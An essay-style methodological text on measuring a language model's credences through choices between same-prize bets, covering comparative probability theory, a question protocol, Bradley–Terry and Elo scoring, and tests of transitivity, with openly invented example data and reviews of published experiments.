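The condition applies to lists of any length. Slinko (2007), in *Additive Representability of Finite Measurement Structures*, explains that a finite part of it is enough for any particular number of outcomes, though no finite part is enough for every number. For strict orders on *n* outcomes, we need to consider only contradictions that use at most *n* + 1 different comparisons, though a comparison may be repeated. *Revealed Invariant Preference* (2024) replaces the infinitely many conditions with a single test for cycles. It extends the order from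 events to lists that assign a whole number to each outcome. For a bundle of tickets, that number could be how many tickets pay if a given team wins.

Most experiments will not produce a complete ranking of the events. Konek considers a game show in which a car is behind one of three doors. Suppose you think door a is more likely than b to hide the car, and b more likely than c, and you have no other opinions. Your ranking violates completeness. It also violates additivity, because you rank a above b but have no view on {a, c} against {b, c}. Yet probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 agree with everything you believe. For a language model that has answered 40 questions about 32 events, we should therefore ask whether any probability agrees with its choices, rather than whether those choices satisfy de Finetti's axioms.

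A single choice of a over b could come from indifference, so it supports only "a is at least as likely as b", while a large majority for a over many repetitions supports "a is more likely than b". *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) studies partial orders that specify these two kinds of comparison separately. A later section uses a linear program to look for a probability that fits a model's choices.

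### Savage's route to a single probability

Savage avoids the counterexample by requiring more events. He assumes that if B is more likely than A, we can divide all the possibilities into finitely many pieces so small that adding any one of them to A still leaves A less likely than B. Five teams alone can't satisfy this condition, but they can if we add a coin that we can toss as often as we like.

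Comparing A with coin tosses gives a number for the model's credence in A. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible sequences, and suppose the model finds them all equally likely. It chooses between a ticket that pays $100 if A happens and one that pays $100 if the coin produces one of the sequences on a list. If the model prefers the ticket on A when the list has 614 sequences and the coin ticket when it has 615, its credence in A lies between 614/1,024 and 615/1,024, or about 0.5996 and 0.6006. With 20 tosses, the interval is about one millionth wide, and it narrows to a single number as the number of tosses grows without limit.

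Conder and Slinko (2004) contrast this positive result for infinite sets with the negative one for five or more outcomes, but the two are compatible. If a model ranked the five teams as in the counterexample, we could measure each of the four leads in coin sequences. The model would then have to break one of the axioms somewhere in the larger order, even though its ranking of the teams alone breaks none.

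De Finetti knew that extra events of this sort could rescue his conjecture, and in the 1930s he had used an unlimited supply of equally likely propositions to obtain numerical probabilities. In 1949 he left them out. Snow suggests that he would have been reluctant to use imaginary coins because he doubted that objective probabilities made sense. Someone who wants to explain belief through comparisons between real events may reasonably object that the numbers then depend too much on a gambling device.

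Savage's assumption guarantees a unique probability, but weaker assumptions can too. Mackenzie (2019), in *A foundation for probabilistic beliefs with or without atoms*, proves the result for some event spaces that contain atoms, which are events with some likelihood that can't be split into two events that each have some likelihood. His conditions still require infinitely many events. A language model can answer only finitely many questions, and its answers will be noisy near the switching point, so in practice we get an interval for the probability.

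### How much a finite ranking fixes

The interval of credences that fit a ranking can be wide. Suppose that exactly one of four events will happen and that the model ranks them A > B > C > D. Its credence in A must be above 1/4, because otherwise the four credences couldn't add up to 1. It must also be below 1, but it could be 0.97, with 0.015, 0.01 and 0.005 for B, C and D.

Bets on combinations narrow the range. If the model takes "B or C" over A, then P(A) is less than P(B) + P(C). These three add up to at most 1, so P(A) is below 1/2. For a model with credences of 0.42, 0.28, 0.19 and 0.11, further choices would have the following effect:

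| Choice added | P(A) lies between |
| --- | --- |
| A over B, B over C, C over D | 0.25 and 1 |
| "B or C" over A | 0.25 and 0.5 |
| A over "B or D" | 0.333 and 0.5 |
| "A or D" over "B or C" | 0.375 and 0.5 |
| "C or D" over B | 0.375 and 0.5 |

If the model gives every event some chance and satisfies the axioms, these seven choices determine the order of all 16 events made from A, B, C and D. Further same-prize bets on those events therefore can't narrow the range of credences that fit the ranking. The model's credence in A is 0.42, but its ranking would be the same if its credences in A, B, C and D were 0.47, 0.26, 0.22 and 0.05.

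*On the Number of Facets of Polytopes Representing Comparative Probability Orders* (2011) describes the probabilities that fit a ranking as a convex set, which means that the average of any two of them also fits. Sometimes only one probability fits a finite ranking, and *Unique subjective probability on finite sets* (1989) finds that the number of such cases grows rapidly with the number of outcomes. These cases require ties, because when every preference is strict, the probabilities can always be changed slightly without changing the ranking. For example, if a, b and c are the only outcomes, and the model is indifferent between a and b and between c and {a, b}, the probabilities must be 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2.

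The width of the range matters only for some purposes. The ranking is enough to check that a model finds one candidate more likely to win an election than another. But if a treatment is worthwhile only above a 45% chance of success, we can't tell from the ranking whether the model would approve it, because the ranking is consistent with both 42% and 47%.

### Matching probabilities

We can narrow down the model's probability for A without changing the prize by adding reference events whose probabilities are known. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, *k* of them red, and someone will draw one at random. The model chooses between a ticket that pays $100 if A happens and one that pays $100 if the ball is red. A model with a credence of 0.42 in A should take the ticket on A when *k* is 41 or less and the urn ticket when *k* is 43 or more. It should be indifferent when *k* is 42, so 0.42 is its matching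 probability for A.

If each question sets *k* to the middle of the remaining range (first 50, then 25 or 75, and so on), seven consistent answers locate the matching probability to within one percentage point. Noisy answers will require more questions. The model with square-root utility, which priced its ticket at 36 although its credence was 0.6, would match that ticket to an urn with 60 red balls.

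Chan, Charness and colleagues (2025), in *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating*, used the method to measure how far people trusted their own answers. Each person saw a grid of 100 black and white squares and estimated the chance that a randomly chosen square was white. An estimate within three percentage points of the truth paid $3. They then chose between keeping this bet and taking a gamble that paid $3 with a known chance, and the chance at which they switched measured their confidence. People were more confident when they saw the grid for 30 seconds than when they saw it for a quarter of a second. The switching point shows how likely people thought their estimate was to be close enough, so someone could be 90% confident in an estimate of 40%. A questioner could offer a language model the same kind of bet on one of its answers being right.

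For a chooser with ordinary credences, the matching probabilities of an event and its complement must add up to 1. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, tested this with bets on which of two shapes was larger. People compared a bet on each shape with lotteries that paid the same prize at known chances, and they could report a range of matching probabilities instead of a single one. Many choices were consistent with subjective expected utility, the theory behind the last section's derivation. The usual theories of aversion to unknown chances rarely explained the choices that weren't. Halevy and colleagues attribute some of these to people being unable to rank the bets at all, which would be a failure of completeness.

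They also warn that when a chooser departs from expected utility, the matching probability depends on belief but does not equal it. For example, a model that dislikes unknown chances may match an event to 38 red balls when it considers the event 42% likely. A later section discusses this problem.

### Dividing the possibilities into equal halves

We can replace the urn with a quantity that has many possible values, such as the highest temperature in Paris on a certain day next July. We look for the temperature at which the model is indifferent between a ticket that pays $100 if the day is hotter and one that pays $100 if it isn't. If that temperature is 26°C, the model's credence is 1/2 that the high will be above 26°C and 1/2 that it won't.

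We then divide each half in the same way. If the model is indifferent between "23°C or below" and "above 23°C, up to 26°C", and between "above 26°C, up to 30°C" and "above 30°C", each of the four intervals has a credence of 1/4. Dividing them again gives intervals with a credence of 1/8 each. All the tickets pay the same prize, so its utility again doesn't affect the comparison, and every ticket concerns the same day's weather.

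The two intervals in each pair are exchangeable events, meaning the chooser doesn't mind if their payoffs are swapped. In *Event Exchangeability*, Chew and Sagi (2005) derive a unique probability from assumptions about exchangeable events, without assuming from the start that the chooser ranks events by likelihood, and without several of Savage's other conditions.

Each round of the halving procedure depends on the one before, so an early error carries forward. If the model's true credence in "26°C or below" is 0.55 instead of 0.5, splitting each side evenly gives the two lower intervals 0.275 each and the two upper intervals 0.225 each. We can catch this by offering tickets on one interval from each side, such as "23°C or below" and "above 30°C". The model would be indifferent if the first split were even, but here it will prefer the cooler interval.

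Indifference is also hard to observe. A model that takes each ticket half the time might rank the events as equally likely, or it might have no ranking of them. People can lack a ranking too. In the experiment by Halevy and colleagues, people could choose a random mixture of the two bets, and some did so in ways that a complete ranking of the bets could not explain. If a questioner treated every such mixture as a 50:50 split, the resulting "halves" would partly reflect how hard the comparison was. The method also needs a quantity that can be divided at almost any point, so it suits temperatures, dates and prices much better than a tournament with five teams.

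### Is comparative confidence basic?

So far, the numbers have been a convenient summary of comparisons. Many of the founders of the subject held a stronger view. Dubois and Fargier attribute to Ramsey, Koopman and de Finetti the idea that belief is comparative before it is numerical, and that a probability measures an underlying order. On this view, a model's credence of 0.42 in A consists in comparisons such as finding A less likely than "B or C".

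Konek gives several reasons to take comparisons seriously. People often lack exact credences, which an incomplete order can represent but a single probability can't. It may also be right to lack them. If your evidence barely bears on the prices of copper and nickel, precise credences about those prices would imply information you don't have. Comparisons may also help to explain what a credence is, since a number like 0.42 is hard to explain without saying what it measures.

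People who accept this can still disagree about what a comparison is. De Finetti and Savage treat it, roughly, as a preference between same-prize bets, while Jeffrey and Joyce treat it as a judgement that helps explain the preference. Konek illustrates the difference with two people in nirvana, who are indifferent between all outcomes and so have no preference between any bets. They could still disagree about which event is more likely. A language model with no interest in any prize would be a similar case.

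The main difficulty for the view is that comparisons can leave out differences that affect what someone does. Take two models that value money in proportion to its amount. One has credences of 0.42, 0.28, 0.19 and 0.11 in the four events, and the other has 0.47, 0.26, 0.22 and 0.05. They rank all 16 events identically, so if their beliefs consisted only of these comparisons, they would have the same beliefs. But if each is offered a $45 ticket that pays $100 if A happens, the model with a credence of 0.47 in A should buy it and the model with 0.42 should not.

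A defender can reply that the models would differ once we include enough other events, such as draws from an urn with 45 red balls. This is a good reply if the models have opinions about those events. If they don't, the defender has to say that neither model has a precise credence in A and explain why one of them buys the ticket.

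## How to put the question to a language model

A language model's choice between two tickets can depend on things unrelated to likelihood, such as which ticket comes first. The following protocol combines standard precautions against such influences. It produces a table of counts, which then has to be turned into a ranking.

### Choosing the events and the payments

Suppose we want a model to rank Spain, France, Brazil and Japan by how likely they are to win the 2030 men's football World Cup. Only one of them can win. The derivation didn't require the events to be mutually exclusive, but this makes later bets on combinations easy to interpret, because the credence in "Spain or Japan wins" is the sum of the credence in Spain winning and the credence in Japan winning.

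The events should also be of one kind. Here a single match settles every bet, so any winning ticket pays on the same day. If one ticket could pay next month and the other only in 2030, a model that prefers early money might choose the first even if it considered that ticket less likely to win. Mixing a World Cup with an interest-rate decision can also introduce the distortion from unknown chances that a later section covers. Past events are a poor choice because their results may be in the model's training data.

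Every ticket pays $100 on a win and $0 on a loss. Stating the $0 payment is useful because a model could otherwise answer as if a losing ticket cost it money.

### The wording

A prompt could read:

> You may have one of two tickets, free of charge.
> Ticket 1 pays $100 if Spain wins the 2030 men's football World Cup, and $0 otherwise.
> Ticket 2 pays $100 if France wins the 2030 men's football World Cup, and $0 otherwise.
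> Which ticket do you take? Answer with 1 or 2 only.

The descriptions of the two tickets differ only in the number and the country. Even a small addition such as "Spain, the reigning European champions" would give the model a reason to choose one ticket.

This prompt asks for no explanation, though many current models reason before they answer unless the user turns that off. The evidence on whether reasoning helps is mixed. When Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang asked GPT-4o to explain which of two answers it was more confident in, its judgements became slightly less useful, partly because it invented evidence and ended up confident in both. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports evidence in favour of reasoning for a newer model, GPT-5.5. It compared the probabilities models reported with those implied by their decisions at a series of thresholds,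 and GPT-5.5's matched less well without thinking than with a medium amount. Neither experiment used same-prize bets. A questioner should use the same setting for all pairs.

### Asking the pairs

Each question goes into a new conversation. If the model's earlier choices were in the same conversation, its later choices might be made to fit them, which would spoil any test of consistency.

Earlier tickets can also change what a new one is worth. Suppose a model with square-root utility has credences of 0.16 in Spain and 0.14 in France, and already holds a ticket on Spain. With a second Spain ticket, it would win $200 if Spain wins, for an expected utility of 0.16 × 14.14, or 2.26. With a France ticket instead, it would win $100 if either country wins, for an expected utility of 0.30 × 10, or 3. The model should take the France ticket even though it finds Spain more likely. The utility of money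 no longer cancels, because the model is choosing between two collections of tickets.

Every pair should appear in both orders, equally often, so that any bias towards the first ticket helps each country about as much as it hurts it. Each order also needs repeating, here 20 times, at a temperature above zero. At temperature zero the repetitions would mostly be copies of one answer, and a near-tie would look like a firm preference. Smolin and Wilder used temperature 1 throughout.

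Four countries make six pairs, so this takes 240 conversations. Forty-eight countries would make 1,128 pairs and take 45,120 conversations. With many events, matching each one with a limited number of random rivals takes fewer conversations.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Always Tell Me The Odds*, reduced the number of comparisons in another way. They asked models which of two statements was more probable given its context, but only for pairs that models had already given similar probabilities. In a same-prize experiment, this shortcut would make the ranking depend partly on the stated probabilities, so it could no longer be an independent check on them.

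### Ties, refusals and unreadable answers

The prompt above forces a choice, so indifference should show up as a roughly even split. A questioner could instead allow "no preference" as an answer and count it as half a win for each side, as *Joint Consistency* (2026) does with ties between candidate answers. But a cautious model may give that answer for every difficult pair, which would hide weak preferences that repeated forced choices could reveal. I would force the choice first and offer "no preference" in a separate run.

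Wang, Jiang and colleagues also asked each question with the statements in both orders, but counted a comparison as a draw unless the model picked the same statement both times. This counts a habit of picking the first option as indifference between the statements. It's better to record both answers and combine them later.

Refusals and answers that a program can't read each need their own column, separate from ties. If a model refuses to bet on some events more than others, the remaining answers may be misleading. Smolin and Wilder kept a case only if all 16 of a model's answers to it were readable. That rule excluded no cases for GPT-5.6 Terra, but it excluded 37% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B.

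### From counts to a ranking

The following results are invented. There were no refusals.

| Pair | First-named country chosen when its ticket came first (of 20) | Chosen when its ticket came second (of 20) | Total (of 40) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spain – France | 17 | 8 | 25 |
| Spain – Brazil | 17 | 12 | 29 |
| Spain – Japan | 20 | 18 | 38 |
| France – Brazil | 17 | 10 | 27 |
| France – Japan | 19 | 17 | 36 |
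| Brazil – Japan | 18 | 14 | 32 |

The model took the first ticket 149 times out of 240 (62%), a moderate preference for that position. This preference matters most in the comparison between Spain and France. If the questioner had always put France first, the model would have chosen Spain only 8 times out of 20 and so favored France.

With both orders combined, the ranking is Spain, France, Brazil, Japan, because each country has a majority against every country below it. However, Spain's 25 to 15 lead over France may be luck, since a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time. To report this honestly, an experimenter would leave the order of those two countries unresolved or ask the model more questions about them.

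Majorities don't always produce a clear ranking like this one. They can form a circle, and when rivals are chosen at random, many pairs are never compared. A simple alternative is to rank events by their average share of wins against all the others, known as the Borda count. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) uses it in a test of transitivity. Here Spain has 77%, France 65%, Brazil 47% and Japan 12%. But if events have different rivals, an event compared mostly with rivals the model finds unlikely will have too high a share. Bradley–Terry and Elo scores adjust for the strength of each event's rivals.

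### Bradley–Terry and Elo scores

The Bradley–Terry model gives each event *i* a positive strength *s*ᵢ and assumes that

chance of choosing *i* over *j* = *s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ).

The best strengths are those that make the observed answers most probable. *Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies* (2026) gives a method for finding them that goes back to Zermelo. Start with any strengths, and replace each one by

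(number of wins of *i*) / (sum over rivals *j* of *n*ᵢⱼ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ)),

where *n*ᵢⱼ is the number of times that *i* and *j* met. Then rescale all the strengths together and repeat until they stop changing.

The rescaling is allowed because doubling every strength leaves every predicted choice the same. If we set Japan's strength to 1, the invented data give the following results:

| Country | Wins (of 120) | Strength | Elo-style rating |
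| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spain | 92 | 13.9 | 1683 |
| France | 78 | 8.9 | 1604 |
| Brazil | 56 | 4.5 | 1487 |
| Japan | 14 | 1.0 | 1225 |

For Spain against France, the model predicts that Spain will be chosen 61% of the time, close to the 62.5% in the data.

The last column contains the same information on the scale of chess ratings. Each rating is the natural logarithm of the strength, multiplied by 400/ln 10 and shifted so that the ratings average 1500. The 400 and the 1500 are conventions. *HEART* (2026) uses this formula to rate language models in emotional-support conversations.

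Chess organisations usually update Elo ratings after each game instead of fitting them all at once. If *R*ᵢ and *R*ⱼ are the current ratings, the expected result for *i* is

*E*ᵢ = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ⱼ − *R*ᵢ)/400)).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with *s*ᵢ = 10^(*R*ᵢ/400). After a win, *R*ᵢ rises by *K*(1 − *E*ᵢ) and the loser's rating falls by the same amount, where *K* sets the step size. A surprising win therefore moves the ratings more than an expected one. The final ratings depend on the order of the comparisons, as *Joint Consistency* points out. Bradley–Terry strengths don't, so Bradley–Terry is the natural choice when the questioner already has all the answers.

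We can fit it as a logistic regression, as *SciArena* (2025) does, with a code for which option came first. If we add a constant, the regression also estimates the language model's preference for the first ticket. To see how uncertain the scores are, we can draw 240 answers at random from the original ones, with replacement, refit the regression, and repeat this 1,000 times. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends using the middle 95% of the resulting scores as a confidence interval.

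The strengths can be read as credences about which of the four is most likely to win only if the model chooses tickets in proportion to its credences, and there is no reason to assume that it does. Dividing each strength by their total gives 49% for Spain, 31% for France, 16% for Brazil and 4% for Japan. But under the logistic rule described earlier, choices become more decisive as the prize becomes more valuable, so a prize with twice the utility would square every strength. The same calculation would then give Spain 66% and Japan 0.3%, although the model's beliefs hadn't changed.

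Under that rule, the ratings do rise in step with credence, but on a scale with an unknown unit and origin. Credences of about 27%, 23%, 16% and 1% would fit the ratings above. So would credences of about 16%, 14%, 11% and 3% in a model that is twice as decisive. (The rest of the probability belongs to other countries.)

The scores also fail when a model always makes the same choice, which should be the easiest case. If a model chose Spain in all 120 of its comparisons, no finite strength would be large enough to fit those choices. A capable model with clear opinions may be this consistent, and counting majorities then works better.

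### The nearest published experiment

Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang used a similar procedure in *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, from February 2025, but with the model's own answers in place of natural events. They tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B on 250 questions from each of 14 multiple-choice sets, which covered science, medicine, law, common sense and other subjects. Each model answered the questions, then saw them in pairs with its answers and picked the answer it was more confident about.

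Each question was compared with 5, 10 or 15 randomly chosen others. Elo, Bradley–Terry and TrueSkill were each used to turn the choices into scores. TrueSkill is related to Elo but also tracks how uncertain each rating is.

They compared the scores with two alternatives. In the direct method, the model states a confidence between 0 and 1 along with its answer. In the self-consistency method, it does this 15 times and a formula combines the results. The main measure was the model's accuracy on the questions it was most confident about, averaged over every possible cut-off (selective AUC). A second measure, AUROC, is the chance that a correct answer has a higher score than an incorrect one. The gains below are in percentage points, for whichever of the three scoring methods did best:

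| Model | Selective AUC: gain over direct | Selective AUC: gain over self-consistency | AUROC: gain over self-consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.1 | 4.9 | 8.2 |
| GPT-4 | 4.1 | 1.0 | −1.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.2 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 3.2 | 1.8 | −1.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.1 | −0.1 | −1.3 |
| Average | 3.5 | 1.7 | 1.2 |

Comparisons consistently do better than asking for a number. Some of the gain probably comes from finer scores. In earlier work, GPT-4 stated a confidence of 0.9 for half of all examples, and such ties had to be broken with random noise. The advantage over self-consistency is much less certain. It holds for four models out of five on the main measure but only two on AUROC, where Llama accounts for most of the average gain. Llama's results also varied by subject, with comparisons doing better on all the science and medical sets and self-consistency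 doing better on the common-sense ones.

Llama kept improving with more comparisons, and its gain over self-consistency rose from 2.2 points at 5 comparisons per question to 4.9 at 15. GPT-4o stopped improving at 10. Seeing its answers also helped GPT-4o, whose selective AUC fell from 87.2% to 81.9% when it had to judge which question was harder without them.

Shrivastava and colleagues mention occasional circular preferences but don't say how many there were. All three scoring methods produce an order even when preferences are circular, so a good score doesn't show that the choices were consistent. They also don't report swapping the two questions in a pair, although random matching puts each question in both positions and should cancel part of any position effect.

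Their Elo settings show how much the scores can depend on the method. Where they had too little data for tuning, they started every question at 1000 and set *K* to 400. A single win between two equally rated questions then moved the ratings to 1200 and 800, which implies a 91% chance of the same result next time. Elo still performed about as well as the other methods, perhaps because the measures used only the order of the scores.

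### What a prize would add

The experiment had no prize, but one would be easy to add: "Ticket 1 pays $100 if your answer to the first question is correct, and $0 otherwise." As with the semi-final tickets, it doesn't matter that both answers can be correct. Adding the prize shouldn't change the order for a model with stable credences.

The prize would give the question a more definite meaning. "More confident" could refer to how familiar a subject feels or how firmly the model would defend its answer, whereas a ticket's payout depends only on whether the answer is correct. The prize would also allow comparisons between unlike events, such as an answer being right and a red ball being drawn from an urn. But mentioning money might cause refusals or change the beliefs we want to measure, as penalties for mistakes did in an experiment described earlier. No one appears to have compared the two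 wordings directly.

### Later work on comparisons

The five models date from 2023 and 2024, and far stronger ones have replaced them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained the least from comparisons, which Shrivastava and colleagues attribute to its good absolute judgements. If newer models are also better at stating probabilities, the gains may have shrunk, but there appears to be no replication on models from 2026.

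The closest later test is in *Always Tell Me The Odds*. Wang, Jiang and colleagues expected comparisons to be easier for a model than direct scoring, and aggregated them with TrueSkill to produce training data. They eventually chose instead to have a second model judge the reasoning behind several direct estimates, because this used computing power most efficiently. The test compared two ways to label data, so it provides little evidence about whether comparisons reveal a model's own credences.

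*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) applied the method to six models, using multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. To measure overconfidence, it rescaled the Elo and TrueSkill scores so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1, averaged them for each language, and subtracted the model's accuracy. This treats the rescaled scores as probabilities, which they aren't. In the invented example, the same rescaling would give Spain a score of 1, although the model is far from certain that Spain will win. Differences between languages may still be informative, but the scores can't show whether a model is overconfident about any one language.

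### Comparing a forecast with a rival forecast

One recent result may seem to show that comparisons also work for natural events. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) had four open-weight models forecast 4,974 events and compared the results with forecasts from markets, crowds and statistical models. They wanted to know when a model's forecast would be closer to the truth than the external one. The models' ordinary stated confidence didn't help predict this, with AUCs between 0.463 and 0.501, where 0.5 is chance. A "comparative self-assessment" reached an AUC of 0.594.

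The comparison, however, was between two forecasts of the same event. The prompt gave the model its own forecast and the external one, and asked it to state the probability that its own would have the lower squared error. There was no prize and no choice between events.

The question also restates the original one. Suppose a market gives a 70% chance that the Federal Reserve will cut interest rates, and the model gives 55%. The market's forecast will be closer to the truth if the Fed cuts, and the model's will be closer if it doesn't. So the probability that the model's forecast is better is the probability of no cut, and a model that still gives a cut a 55% chance should answer 45%. Offering a $100 ticket on each forecast being closer would therefore amount to offering same-prize bets on a cut and on no cut.

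The self-assessment also had an advantage, since the model saw the external forecast. A measure of disagreement between the forecasts, with no self-assessment, did almost as well, at 0.589. So the result is weak evidence for comparative questions in general, and it doesn't bear on whether a model can rank separate events.

### Does a hypothetical prize matter to a model?

The model won't receive the $100. A questioner could promise to give the money to charity and do so, but the model usually has no way to check. It's reasonable to wonder whether a hypothetical prize can motivate a model at all.

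The method only needs the model to choose as someone who wanted the prize would, whether or not it wants anything. Smolin and Wilder's bets suggest that strong models can do this. A winning bet gained 2, 4, 9 or 19 points and a losing bet lost one point, so the break-even probabilities were 33%, 20%, 10% and 5%. The points couldn't be exchanged for anything, yet of the three models whose thresholds they plotted, the strongest, GPT-5.6 Terra, had thresholds closest to the break-even probabilities. The payoffs evidently worked as an instruction. The weaker models' reluctance to bet should matter less in a same-prize question, where both options are bets.

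If the prize has no influence, there are several ways it could show in the data:

- A model that ignores the tickets and takes whichever comes first would choose Spain perhaps 19 times out of 20 when Spain is first and once when it is second. After averaging, every pair would be close to even.
- A model that picks the more familiar name would produce a clear ranking that has little to do with likelihood. One check is to offer a ticket on "Spain wins" against a ticket on "Spain wins the final on penalties". The first pays whenever the second does, and the name is the same, so a model that pursues the prize should take the first.
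- A model might read the question as "Which is more likely?" and disregard the money. To find out, we can set the prize to $0. Someone who cared only about the payment would then have no reason to prefer either ticket, so an unchanged ranking would suggest that the money played no part.

The last result would weaken one argument for using bets, though it wouldn't make the ranking wrong. Economists tend to trust choices over statements because people lose something by choosing badly. If the model chooses the same tickets when nothing is at stake, its choices are closer to statements about which event is more likely, and we have no special reason to think they are more sincere than the probabilities it states.

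## Do the choices form a consistent order?

In the invented World Cup answers, Spain had a majority against all three other countries, France against two and Brazil against one, so the choices formed a consistent order. A real model might instead choose the ticket on Spain over France, France over Brazil, and Brazil over Spain. No credences fit this cycle, because Spain would have to be more likely to win than itself.

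### Counting cycles

One measure of consistency is the share of triples (sets of three events) that form a cycle, compared with the share expected from random choices. Three events make three pairs, so a model's answers can fall into eight patterns. Two of these are cycles, one in each direction, and the other six are the possible orders of the three events. A model that flipped a coin for every answer would therefore produce cycles in 25% of triples on average, so a result of 75% consistent triples would be no better than chance.

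Once the model has compared every pair, we can count the cycles from each event's number of wins. A triple has no cycle exactly when one event beats both of the others. An event with *s* wins beats both others in *s*(*s* − 1)/2 triples, and adding this up over all events gives the number of triples without a cycle. The invented data have 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, which gives 3 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 4, so none of the four triples is a cycle. If Japan had beaten Spain, the wins would be 2, 2, 1 and 1, and two of the four triples would be cycles.

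In 1940, Kendall and Babington Smith turned this count into a coefficient of consistency, which is 1 minus the number of cycles divided by the largest number possible. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) recommends it as a quick check before relying on a language model's ranking. Random choices score higher when there are few events. Four events can have at most two cycles, and random choices produce one on average, which gives an average score of 0.5. With 30 events, the average is about 0.09.

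A whole order is much harder to produce by luck. Choices made by coin flip avoid every cycle 37.5% of the time with four events, 12% with five and 0.24% with seven.

### What transitivity means when answers vary

A model that picks Spain over France 25 times out of 40 has given both answers, so we need a rule for what counts as its choice. Weak stochastic transitivity uses the majority answer. It requires that if the model picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it also picks A over C at least half the time. This rule suits a model that has one ranking and sometimes departs from it by mistake.

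But a model may have several rankings. As Smolin and Wilder found, its credence can depend on which line of reasoning it happens to take. Suppose it follows each of these three equally often:

| Line of reasoning | Ranking |
| --- | --- |
| Squad quality | Spain, France, Brazil |
| Tournament experience | France, Brazil, Spain |
| Recent results | Brazil, Spain, France |

Two of the three lines of reasoning put Spain above France, two put France above Brazil, and two put Brazil above Spain. The majorities form a cycle even though each line's ranking is transitive.

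The mixture model allows for this. It asks whether the choice frequencies could come from drawing a transitive order at random each time. If the model takes A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time, at least 80% of its draws must have A above B and B above C, so it must take A over C at least 80% of the time. In general,

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1,

where P is the frequency of a choice. For up to five events, a mixture exists exactly when every triple satisfies this condition in every arrangement. With more events, we have to search directly for weights on the possible orders that reproduce all the frequencies.

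A model can pass either test and fail the other. The three lines of reasoning pass the mixture test but fail weak stochastic transitivity. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) describe the opposite case, a chooser that always takes A over B and B over C but takes A over C only half the time. It passes weak stochastic transitivity, but no mixture of orders fits its choices, because any order that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C.

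### Harmless cycles and systematic ones

Near-ties produce cycles even in a model with sensible credences. Suppose its choices follow the logistic rule, and it chooses A over B and B over C 55% of the time each. If we ask about each pair once, we will see a cycle about 24% of the time, almost as often as if the model were choosing at random. If both rates are 90%, the figure drops to 2%.

More repetitions usually show which kind of cycle we have. These are two invented cycles, with 40 answers for each pair:

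| | A over B | B over C | C over A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probably harmless | 22 | 21 | 23 |
| Systematic | 33 | 31 | 34 |

If 40 answers were chosen by flipping a fair coin, they would split at least as unevenly as 22 to 18 about 64% of the time, but at least as unevenly as 31 to 9 less than once in 1,000 tries. We should therefore treat the three events in the first row as about equally likely, while more data will not remove the cycle in the second row.

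Under Bradley–Terry, a triple is equally likely to cycle in either direction, whatever the strengths of the events. So if fresh runs keep producing "A over B, B over C, C over A" and almost never the reverse, near-ties are not a good explanation for the cycles.

Finally, harmless cycles should involve events that are close in the overall ranking. Pokharel and colleagues cite work by Xu and others in which models comparing pairs of texts made intransitive choices more often when the texts were similar in quality. A cycle is more worrying if it includes both the top-ranked event and one ranked far below it.

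### Transitivity in language models

The following experiments did not use bets on events, but some of their lessons carry over.

The earliest study found little evidence against transitivity. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, used gambles from experiments on people. A typical question offered a 7/24 chance of $5.00 or an 8/24 chance of $4.75. Because the prizes differ and the chances are given, these choices show attitudes to risk rather than beliefs. Ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models chose among five sets of five gambles, in six formats and both orders, for a total of 60,000 choices. For each language model, set and format, the researchers compared each of the two transitivity conditions with a statistical model that allows any choice frequencies. Only 11 of these 600 comparisons gave clear evidence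 against transitivity, ten of them against the mixture condition. All 11 involved versions tuned for chat or instructions, and seven involved Llama 3 8B Instruct.

However, a model can pass this test without weighing the gambles. The researchers pooled the two presentation orders, so a model that always took the first gamble would appear to choose each one half the time, and even splits on every pair satisfy both conditions. The untuned base models had no clear violations, and the mixture model consistently described their choices best. We would expect the same results from models that answered at random or by position.

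Newer models were less consistent on moral questions. Wasson and colleagues asked GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick which of two situations was morally worse, such as a boy throwing rocks at cows or a student copying a classmate's exam answers. Each model saw six sets of seven situations, with each pair presented both ways round. The researchers turned reasoning off and calculated choice probabilities from the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the first token of the answer, so they didn't need to repeat questions. The majority choices formed an order in 36 of the 60 cases, and in 10 of 12 for GPT-5.2. The model followed one order with at least 90% probability on every pair in only 8 cases, and a mixture of orders fitted only 13.

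The choices formed a consistent order in 36 of 60 cases, far more often than the 0.24% expected from coin flips. But much of this order depended on the layout of the question. Swapping the two situations in each pair changed the ranking or the pattern of violations in 26 of 30 cases. In one set, Grok's ranking almost reversed.

Answers to same-prize bets could easily form a consistent order even if the model ignores which event is more likely. For example, if the questioner always lists the two countries in a pair alphabetically, a model that always takes the first ticket will rank them Brazil, France, Japan, Spain, with no cycles. Reversing every pair will produce the opposite ranking, also with no cycles. We therefore need to test the answers from each presentation order separately, as well as the pooled answers.

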